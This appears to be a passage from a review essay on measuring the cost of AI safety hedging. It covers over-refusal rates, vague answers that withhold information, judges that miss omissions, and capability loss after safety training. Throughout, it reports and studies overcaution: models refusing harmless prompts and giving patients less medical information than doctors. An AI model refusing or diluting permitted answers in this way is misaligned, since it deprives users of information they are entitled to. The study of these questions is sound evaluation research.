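Hedging probably doesn't account for the whole 26%. Asking for a professional tone lowered marks by 13% and 20%, so part of the loss may come from adding any instruction about style. A 26% lower mark also doesn't mean 26% less information. In the study's main tests, GPT-4o gave Llama's ordinary answers an average mark of about 8.9. A 26.4% drop would bring that to about 6.6, which still counts as good coverage in the study's scoring guide. For Qwen, the win rate was 100% for both hedging and plain language, although plain language lowered marks almost twice as much.

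The experiment tests the effect of a prompt instruction, not of safety training. Almost none of the 40 questions would make a safety-trained model cautious, and both models tested are small. The result is best read as a warning to companies that add a hedging policy to a chatbot's prompt.

#### How much content disappeared

The study's other evidence comes from bans on lists, punctuation such as commas, and particular words such as "the". These bans reduced comprehensiveness by an average of 14% to 48% across seven chat models, depending on the model and the judge. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the bans to check whether the shorter answers had lost content or only padding.

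For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 separate claims in each unrestricted answer and then checked whether the restricted answer contained each claim, accepting paraphrases. On average, 49.8% of the claims appeared in the restricted answers, which were 49.0% as long as the unrestricted ones. This suggests that the models cut substantive claims as well as padding.

But the count can't show that half the information was lost, because it leaves out any new claims in the restricted answers. When Mistral-7B had to avoid lists, only 59% of the original claims survived, even though its answers were 5% longer than before and two judges rated them about as comprehensive (one 3% lower, the other 5% higher). Two good answers to a broad question can make different points, so the count needs a control that compares two unrestricted answers. Measuring safety hedging by counting surviving claims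 will require the same control.

Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering also compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was restricted or why. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria.

| Change in people's marks under the bans | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key ideas | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
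| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

The study reports that marks for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as marks for presentation. The information average leaves out correctness, although the study lists it as an information criterion. Including it lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.0. The loss of content still looks real, but readability marks also fell, which suggests that a poor overall impression may have lowered every mark.

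#### Single scores against pairs

For Llama-3.1-8B, the bans lowered the scores GPT-4o-mini gave by 3.5% when it saw one answer at a time, and by 23.4% when it saw both. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that scoring answers one at a time misses most of the damage. A judge who hasn't seen the longer answer may well find a short, accurate one good enough.

However, the two tests used different criteria and instructions. The single-answer judge rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. The pairwise judge rated comprehensiveness and usefulness, and was told to use the whole scale and to count "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness. These differences could matter a lot for the ban on lists, where single-answer scoring found no loss and pairwise scoring found a 12.9% loss. That gap was measured with one model and one judge,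 and a fair test would use the same criteria and instructions for both methods.

#### Answering first and rewriting afterwards

The models wrote longer answers under the bans if they first answered without them. With a ban in the prompt, Llama and Mistral wrote about half as much as usual and Qwen wrote 13% as much. When they answered without the ban and then rewrote the answer to obey it, Llama kept 96% of the usual length, Mistral 91% and Qwen 59%. Qwen's explanation of vaccines, for example, was 402 words long without a ban, 55 when it had to avoid "the" from the start, and 323 when it rewrote its first answer to remove the word.

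Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues interpret this as a failure of planning. In versions of the same three models without chat training, the bans changed comprehensiveness by only −11% to +7%, which supports that view. But the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, and the test covered only ten questions and two bans.

The rewriting test didn't include the hedging instruction, but there is a hint that its results would be similar. Language-model judges in the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues gave higher marks to texts that a model had rewritten in noncommittal language. If the results are similar, hedging a finished answer would remove much less content than asking for a hedged answer from the start.

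### Training for safe completions

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) is closer to the question of safety hedging, because it changes how a model learns to be cautious. The model first learns from examples in which it consults the safety policy and chooses between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. It then practises on further requests and receives a reward of

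r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has h = 1 and s = 0.2, a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. A clear or severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing however helpful it is.

This is close to maximising usefulness under a safety limit, but multiplying h by s lets a gain in one offset some loss in the other. A mildly unsafe answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would score higher than the perfectly safe overview. Helpfulness also includes indirect help, such as safer alternatives or a well-explained refusal, so h can rise without the user learning any more about what they asked.

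To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that resembled its o4-mini and differed only in safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give safe completions. Both models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use four times. A grading model marked each reply as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests, where the user might or might not mean harm, and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its helpfulness was slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than a point higher on malicious ones. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a partial answer or useful alternative scores 3. Much of the gain on malicious requests must therefore come from more constructive refusals, which don't restore information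 that a legitimate user lost.

#### The bias from scoring only safe answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* averages helpfulness only over replies marked safe. This keeps dangerous answers from earning credit, but it can mean that models are compared on different requests. Suppose two models each receive the same 50 easy and 50 hard requests, and both answer the easy ones safely and fully, scoring 4. On the hard ones, the first model refuses and scores 1, while the second gives dangerous answers, which the evaluator drops. The first model averages 2.5 and the second 4.0, even though they were equally helpful on every request the second handled safely.

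In OpenAI's test, the refusal-trained model lost more of its ambiguous requests this way. If those requests were the hardest to answer safely, the small reported gain from safe completions is an underestimate. Dropping 10% of a model's replies can shift its average by up to 0.3 points on this scale. A shift that size matters for a small difference, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a point on malicious requests, where the two models were about equally safe.

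One remedy is to compare the models only on requests that both answered safely. Another, which Uppaal and colleagues use in OpenSafeIntent, is to score unsafe replies as zero. In the example, both models would then average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a bare refusal also scores zero. This removes the second model's false advantage but gives refusals and unsafe replies the same score, so the evaluator needs to report safety separately.

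#### What human reviewers preferred

OpenAI also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated the safety of each reply and then chose the more helpful one. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. That is a lead of 99 points on the Bradley–Terry scale if ties are excluded, or 81 if each tie counts as half a win.

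Reviewers also compared how well the replies balanced helpfulness against the risk of harm, and again favoured the safe-completion model. A comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with the older, refusal-trained o3 gave similar results. GPT-5 Thinking scored 90% on safety and 56% on helpfulness, compared with 85% and 32% for o3, though the two models differ in much more than safety training.

The human helpfulness result is stronger evidence than the automatic one because reviewers compared every pair of replies, safe or not. But like the rest of the study, it only compares one kind of caution with another.

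#### Later findings

Later work suggests that a vague answer can lose useful detail and still reveal hazardous information. Uppaal and colleagues sorted replies to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave. Their judge marked 58% of high-level answers on the original topic as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It marked 19% as unsafe when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task. The true rates may be higher, because the judge rated harm about 0.7 points lower than people did, on a scale from 0 to 3, in a check on one model's replies to ambiguous requests.

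Safety also depended on wording. Given five versions of the same ambiguous request, models answered all five safely 53% of the time and gave some safe and some unsafe replies 25% of the time. Ratings based on one wording of each request may therefore be unreliable for individual topics.

Changing the refusal examples may also help. *Refuse without Refusal* found that models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements. The advantage held as the safety data grew from 256 examples to 2,048.

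### Omissions that raters don't notice

People can like a vague answer because they don't know what is missing. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 American participants to play a user with a harmless or malicious motive, then showed them requests and replies. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer, and included answers that seemed cooperative but were deliberately vague. Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Of the replies that withheld information, they liked the vague ones best. Compared with a full answer, a vague one lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and transparency by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

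The result for transparency is odd, since a flat refusal makes it clear that the answer is being withheld and a vague reply doesn't. Participants were also role-playing and didn't need the information, so they would never discover that it was missing. These ratings are good evidence of how a reply feels to read but weak evidence of what it conveys.

Language models used as judges often miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a sound note and a copy in which one fact had been deleted, added or altered. Eight judge designs scored the notes against a transcript of the consultation. They scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the wording of the judge's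 instructions or taking votes didn't fix this.

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better. The most sensitive version still detected only 37% of notes with omissions, and it falsely flagged 6% of sound notes. The method failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the trouble detecting omissions may be specific to machines. But those physicians were experts looking for mistakes, and chatbot users usually lack that expertise and have no reason to look.

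Scoring rules can lead even experts to miss omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on 60 medical scenarios designed to set caution against the patient's needs. Among the replies scored by both judges, a structured evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 found harm from omission in 551, but a simpler judge gave 477 of these (87%) a score of zero for such harm. Two physicians who used the simpler judge's rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore blames the rules, which allowed only a low omission score for a refusal that referred the user to usable help. The structured evaluation may also have been too severe.

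Gringras tests omission better, using a list of six to eight critical actions that a physician wrote for each scenario. The study also gave each model the same case twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Models did 13 percentage points worse for patients on actions that conflicted with safety training, but showed no significant difference on other actions. The two versions differed in wording and some clinical details, but the pattern suggests that the models left out information they could have given. A rater couldn't tell this from a single reply to a patient.

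### Length and confident wording

Raters can also respond to qualities they were supposed to ignore. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies for which a judge model had a preference and rewrote the losing reply to sound more confident, wordy or flattering. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each reply separately. Confident wording alone changed its preference in 35.5% of pairwise comparisons and 9.0% of cases with separate scores.

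This bias is a particular problem for measuring hedging, because the full answer usually sounds more confident than the cautious one. Raters could prefer it for its tone even if both contain the same facts. To separate the effect of tone from that of content, an evaluator can rewrite full answers in a hesitant tone without removing any information, then measure how much the ratings fall. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length, as Yoon and colleagues did for Safety Cost, helps control for wordiness.

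Scoring replies one at a time would reduce the bias, but partly because it detects fewer differences of any kind. In another of Tripathi and colleagues' tests, all the replies followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. Judges scoring one reply at a time correctly gave ties in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing pairs did so in only 2% to 7%. The same tendency towards equal scores could hide a real loss of detail. All the judges were language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to people.

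### Raters without the relevant expertise

A rater who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether an omitted fact was important, and may accept a mistake that is stated confidently. OpenAI chose reviewers with a strong record on professional tasks, but one person is unlikely to be an expert on everything from chemistry to fraud. The reviewers' judgment of which reply seemed more helpful is still relevant, since ordinary users are rarely experts either, but it is a less reliable measure of how much correct information each reply contained.

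Experts also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from hospital summaries written by a language model. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those. Giving raters a list of possible omissions saves them from having to find each one themselves, but one expert's judgment of which ones matter isn't enough.

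Written definitions of severity can help graders agree. In work by Fox and colleagues, two language models graded the importance of medical details without a written guide and barely agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.18), while a different pair with a guide reached 0.66. In a later check with the guide, clinicians' grades matched the existing ones exactly in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

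An expert's answer isn't a reliable checklist by itself. When Fox and colleagues had models audit 98 clinicians' notes against the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections the most common discrepancy was a missing fact. For chatbot answers, several experts could instead agree on the important facts before seeing any replies. The evaluator could then turn those facts into questions for the reader test, instead of asking raters whether a reply seems complete.

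## Measuring the cost to the model as a whole

Refusal counts, ratings and reader tests all compare particular answers, but safety training can also change abilities unrelated to caution. A model might answer every question about paracetamol in full but get worse at algebra, or stop discussing paracetamol while remaining as good at algebra as before. Most published figures for the alignment tax come from tests of general ability, so they would reflect the decline in algebra but not the loss of advice about paracetamol. Two theoretical approaches measure how much training changed the model's output probabilities or its internal representations.

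### Capability scores before and after safety training

The usual measure is a difference in benchmark scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it, so an improvement is a negative tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count only losses:

tax = max(score before − score after, 0).

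Counting only losses, with gains set to zero, can make noise look like a real loss. If training changed nothing and the measured difference had a standard deviation of 2 points, the plain difference would average zero over many tests, but the losses-only measure would average 0.8 points.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large losses in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer (*Safety Tax*). They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. They compared two sets of training data: their own DirectRefusal dataset, in which every reply is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and a sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset with much longer reasoning. The reasoning score is the average over two mathematics tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

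| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

The model lost more from DirectRefusal than it had gained from reasoning training. The loss of 7.1 points with SafeChain is less certain, because nearly half of it comes from three fewer correct answers on a mathematics contest with only 30 questions. Safety training can also reduce a model's ability without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8 points and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

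Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But DirectRefusal trains a model to think briefly as well as to refuse. The study didn't include a control trained on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning, which would have shown how much of the loss came from caution.

#### How the wording of the training data affects the tax

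Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that the problem was unfamiliar text. Safety examples usually come from other models or from people, and training on them could pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. The researchers had s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same model, rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. They also measured how often models trained on the original wording refused harmless XSTest questions.

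| Safety data | Reasoning score, original wording | Reasoning score, reworded | Harmless questions refused, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 18.8% |

With DirectRefusal, rewording the training examples cut the loss from 39.3 points to 9.1, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3. The reworded examples still taught the model to refuse, so learning to refuse can't have caused most of the original loss. In another run, Xie and colleagues used the reworded data with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The model scored 98.7 on safety, a very large gain, and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its score before safety training.

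The explanation is less certain. As Xie and colleagues added more unmodified examples, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like the original model's and its accuracy fell, but this is only a correlation. Two experiments that appear to use the same set-up, with 600 unmodified examples, gave accuracies of 16.4% and 29.0%, so single runs may vary a lot.

The last column of the table matters more for measuring hedging. Training on R1-ACT reduced the model's reasoning ability twice as much as training on STAR-1, but led to far fewer refusals of harmless questions. This may be partly because the R1-ACT model was less cautious overall. It gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions in a separate safety test, compared with 17% for the STAR-1 model. Still, a developer who compared the datasets only by loss of reasoning ability would choose STAR-1, and people with harmless but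 sensitive-sounding questions would get many more refusals.

#### Small taxes with many refusals

The SAVeR² method is designed to keep safety training from weakening a model's reasoning. At each step, it calculates one change to the model's weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. It also trains the model on mathematics, coding and general questions at the same time.

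The method raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered its average on five capability tests only from 65.5 to 64.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered the capability average to 61.8. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the tax. That is roughly true of the averages, but the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The extra practice at reasoning could also be hiding a loss that safety training caused.

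A tax of 0.7 points would not show how often the same 7-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts. After training, it refused 48% of them, averaged over three over-refusal tests, up from 5% before. Adding harmless prompts to the training data lowered the rate to 22%.

Refusals can also lower a capability score when the test touches on sensitive subjects, as happened when Fable 5 refused medical exam questions. Evaluators should therefore report refusals and the accuracy of the remaining answers alongside the total score.

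Combining test scores into one number can also mislead. The OGPSA method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* also removes part of each safety update to protect other abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary two-stage safety training lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With OGPSA, the score was 64.0, although MMLU fell slightly further than with ordinary training. OGPSA raised the study's summary figure, "average gain", from 34.0% to 42.7%. The published scores show that this figure is the average percentage change over ten tests, four of them safety tests. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 points of the increase, because its share of correct answers rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

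These results suggest that how much capability a model loses depends heavily on how developers train it. *Alignment Pretraining*, which adds synthetic text about AI to a model's original training data, also reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

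### Reward against distance from the original model

Benchmarks cover only the abilities someone thought to test. KL divergence can be measured without a list of abilities, because it compares the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers before and after training. Many alignment methods already reward the model for good answers and subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model.

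Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the most reward that a model can gain for a given divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to answer y, q(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reward and λ the price of divergence. Training tries to maximise

average reward under q − λ D(q‖p).

The best possible q multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

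q(y) = p(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/λ) under the base model and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = λ ln [q(y)/p(y)] + λ ln Z.

Averaging this equation over the trained model's answers gives that model's average reward, and averaging it over the base model's answers gives the base model's. Subtracting one from the other removes Z and leaves

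gain = λ [D(q‖p) + D(p‖q)].

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers with rewards of 0 and 1, and λ = 1. After the best possible training, the better answer has a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.731. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.731, a gain of 0.231. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.111 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.120 nats. They add up to 0.231, which matches the gain, consistent with the formula.

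Earlier work gave only an upper limit on the gain, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. In this example, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.236, which is already close to the exact gain. The new formula is exact and needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed.

#### Estimating the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to calculate the gain without the trained model. An evaluator samples answers from the base model, scores them, and weights each one by e^(r/λ)/Z. The gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. In the example, the two answers have weights of 0.54 and 1.46, so the weighted average is 0.731. The divergence is the weighted average reward divided by λ, minus ln Z, which here is 0.731 − 0.620, or 0.111 nats.

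Repeating this for many values of λ traces a frontier, the highest reward attainable at each divergence. This frontier limits how far the model moves, whereas the leakage-limited frontier F(ε) limits what its answers reveal.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with the frontier, using one model trained for safety and another trained to summarise Reddit posts. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, stayed close to the frontier throughout. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods, fell well below it at every divergence tested, so they changed the models more than their gains in reward required. However, best-of-N needs more computation per answer, since the model has to write N answers for every one it gives.

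At the high-divergence end of the frontier, the agreement with best-of-N resulted partly from how the frontier was estimated. The researchers used 10,000 samples per prompt for the estimate and tested N up to 10,000. As λ shrinks, the estimated frontier approaches the highest reward among its 10,000 samples, which is what best-of-10,000 selects. The estimated divergence also can't exceed ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. The comparison is more informative at smaller divergences.

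#### Distance is different from lost information

The calculation closely resembles rate-distortion theory, with divergence in place of bits and a minimum reward in place of a maximum distortion. If distortion is defined as negative reward, both solutions weight possible outputs by an exponential of their score. Mutual information is also an average KL divergence, but alignment training uses divergence from a fixed base model that already responds to the prompt. The result therefore measures how much the model changed, regardless of whether the change helps the user.

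Suppose a base model answers the dosing question in full half the time, at random, and otherwise gives the vague advice. It conveys 1.5 bits on average. Training it to always answer in full produces a divergence of 1 bit and raises the information to 2 bits. Training it to always be vague also produces a divergence of 1 bit but lowers the information to 1 bit. If the base model instead always answered in full, using two equally common wordings, training it to use only one of them would also produce a divergence of 1 bit but leave the information unchanged.

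A small divergence is still reassuring because, by Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.1. This bound applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure the divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call KL divergence a proxy for how much general capability a model retains, but they measured it on safety and summarising prompts and did not test other abilities.

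A model could lie exactly on the frontier and still hedge far too much if the reward is wrong. If the reward model mistakenly gives vague answers an extra 0.5, the best possible training multiplies the odds of a vague answer over a full one by 1.6 when λ = 1, but by 148 when λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that errors in the reward do more damage as λ gets smaller.

### The angle between safety and capability

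A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) assumes that moving in one direction in this space makes a model safer, and that moving in other directions improves particular capabilities. Safety training shifts the model's representations by a vector δ of length at most B. The gain in safety, ΔS, is how far δ moves them in the safety direction, and the change in a capability, ΔC, is how far δ moves them in that capability's direction.

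For one capability at an angle α to safety, the most safety attainable is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions. With one capability, τ = cos² α. Training that leaves capability unchanged can improve safety by at most B√(1 − τ). The table uses B = 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Most safety with capability unchanged | Change in capability at the greatest possible safety |
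|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At an angle of zero, Young's formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young instead calls the trade-off unavoidable at this angle, and writes that a tax rate of 1 means any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That trade-off occurs at 180°. The tax rate, τ, is the same at both angles because squaring the cosine removes its sign. It measures how tightly safety and capability are linked, and is a tax only when one rises as the other falls. Young does allow for a "negative tax", in which better capability helps safety, but anyone reporting τ should also report the sign of the cosine.

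The two training methods described earlier differ in the same way. SAVeR² changes a safety update only when the update conflicts with reasoning. OGPSA removes any part of the update that overlaps with the abilities it protects, including parts that would have improved them.

#### Assumptions and evidence

The theory depends on safety and capability each corresponding to a fixed direction in the model's internal space, and on the shift being small. Over a larger shift, those directions may change. The theory also describes an average over many prompts, so it can't be used to identify which answers lost information.

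Young reports no experiments, but shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, such as a training method that avoids capability directions and usually loses less than 1% of capability. Young says these findings aren't evidence for the theory, because many other theories would fit them equally well. Among them, Young cites *Safety Tax* as showing that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, but this is doubtful because Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning and couldn't compare it with other abilities.

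The theory makes a testable prediction that part of the tax rate should shrink in larger models. Some overlap between safety and a capability may be accidental, because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If the directions of m unrelated capabilities are random, this accidental overlap adds about m/d to the tax rate of a model with d dimensions, or 0.01 for 40 capabilities and 4,000 dimensions. Other overlap would remain at any size. Young suggests chemistry as an example, because the same knowledge can serve both safe and dangerous purposes.

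Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough early comparison between model sizes. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's scores less than the 7-billion-parameter model's on both mathematics tests the two models shared, but more on GPQA (24.7 points against 14.1). These changes are probably too large for the theory to apply, and nobody measured the angles.

### Limits on reward models and human feedback

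Researchers have also used the information bottleneck in alignment training. Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, and can pick up irrelevant cues along with real preferences. A bottleneck compresses the reward model's internal representation to remove those cues. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla found that compressing reward models trained on safety preferences removed the irrelevant features entirely but also weakened the safety-relevant ones. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the standard models had a higher average score than the best compressed version.

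Liu and Shukla call this a massive alignment tax. But the loss is in the model that judges answers, and it could affect a chatbot's users only if developers trained the chatbot with that judge. The result still shows that compressing towards a relevant variable can weaken useful features along with useless ones.

Feedback from people has limits as well. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person giving feedback as a communication channel that can convey at most C bits about what people want. If there are M equally likely possibilities and any wrong choice counts as a complete failure, the failure rate is at least

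1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

A model choosing among 1,024 possibilities with 4 bits of feedback will be wrong at least half the time. More training examples can lower that minimum only if they provide more bits of information about the target. The limit could explain why a model misjudges how cautious people want it to be, but it doesn't measure what the resulting caution removes from an answer.

Nixon (2026) studies how much information an agent must send to a second agent, which has less memory, for the second to act as the first intends (*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*). In one example, the first agent can distinguish 781 kinds of situation and the second only 289. If all of them are equally common, the first must send at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.4 bits, per step. Below that rate, some of its intentions are lost however well the two agents design their messages.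 This minimum comes from the difference in memory and would be the same if neither agent had any safety training.

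## Comparing the measures and turning them into a price

Suppose a company tests two chatbot policies on harmless questions, each with four equally likely answers. Policy A refuses 10% of the questions at random and answers the rest in full. Policy B never refuses but hedges every answer. The figures are illustrative and come from the earlier reader test. A full answer gives the reader 1.76 bits, and the reader is then right 97% of the time. A hedged answer gives 0.64 bits, and the reader is right 70% of the time. After a refusal, the reader guesses and is right 25% of the time.

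Policy A conveys 0.9 × 1.76, or 1.58 bits per question, so it loses 0.18 bits. Policy B loses 1.1 bits.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 10% | 0% | B |
| Bits lost per question | 0.18 | 1.1 | A |
| Reader's accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Graded answer score, 0 to 100 | 90 | about 50 | A |
| Pairwise wins | about 70% | about 30% | A, if judges notice what is missing |

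The refusal rate depends on the labelling rule. The judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) is instructed to count any substantive response as an answer, even with warnings, which gives B a refusal rate of 0%. *Refuse without Refusal* uses a stricter rule that treats surface-level advice as a refusal, which could give B a rate close to 100%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) scores responses from 0 for a refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for heavy hedging. That scale ranks the policies in the same order as bits do and costs no more than a yes-or-no label, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

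The pairwise result uses the win rates from the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where people preferred a full answer to a vague one 75% of the time and a vague one to a refusal 80% of the time. A then wins 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 70% of comparisons. Real voters may be harder on refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena in which ethical refusals cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. If refusals won only 8% of the time in this example, A would still win 68% of comparisons.

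Judges that overlook omissions could reverse the result. A wins most comparisons only if judges prefer the full answer to the hedged one at least 53% of the time. The language-model judges that Fox and colleagues tested marked down notes with a missing fact in only 50% to 63% of pairs. At those rates, A would win 47% to 59% of comparisons.

### What each measure detects

Few studies apply several measures to the same answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 harmless prompts to compare three ways of training Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 checked each reply for refusal and rated its helpfulness and correctness from 1 to 5. A reply counted as useful if it did not refuse and scored at least 4 on both ratings. The middle column is calculated by subtraction.

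| Training method | Refused | Answered, but not useful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.5% | 12.0% | 68.5% |
| ACTOR | 14.5% | 13.0% | 72.5% |
| GOAL | 9.0% | 12.5% | 78.5% |

The refusal rate ranks the three methods correctly but misses about one reply in eight under each. Some of those replies may have been wrong rather than cautious.

*EmoRSS* (2026), which tries to reduce refusals triggered by emotional wording, describes replies that acknowledged the user's feelings without addressing the request, another failure that refusal counts miss. On 128 harmless requests, the method raised the number of substantive answers from 98 to 112 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 110 to 119 for Qwen3-8B. Part of each increase came from replacing replies that were not refusals.

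Ratings have a different weakness, which is that people can be pleased with an answer that misleads them. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), which tested models that are now old, people solving crosswords rated one model the most helpful on every puzzle. It significantly improved their accuracy on only one puzzle, and they did worse with its help on another.

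The table below is a judgment based on the evidence so far. "Useful uncertainty" means a hedge that lets the reader recognize when an answer is likely to be wrong.

| Measure | Refusal | Omission | Vagueness | Padding | Useful uncertainty | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Yes | No | Only if the labels count it | No | No | No |
| Graded answer score | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No, counts it as hedging | No |
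| Ratings and pairwise votes | Yes | If raters notice | Usually | Unreliably | Partly | If raters know the subject |
| Reader test in bits | Yes | If a question covers it | Yes | Only with real, hurried readers | Yes | Yes |
| Text estimators such as GEM | Yes | Partly | Weakly | No | Weakly | Weakly |
| General capability tests | Only on sensitive questions | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Padding is the hardest to detect. A measure of the bits an ideal reader gains excludes padding by design, and practical estimators can miss it too. Darrin and colleagues found that their estimate correlated with whether a summary contained the main ideas, but not with how repetitive it was.

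| Measure | Main cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
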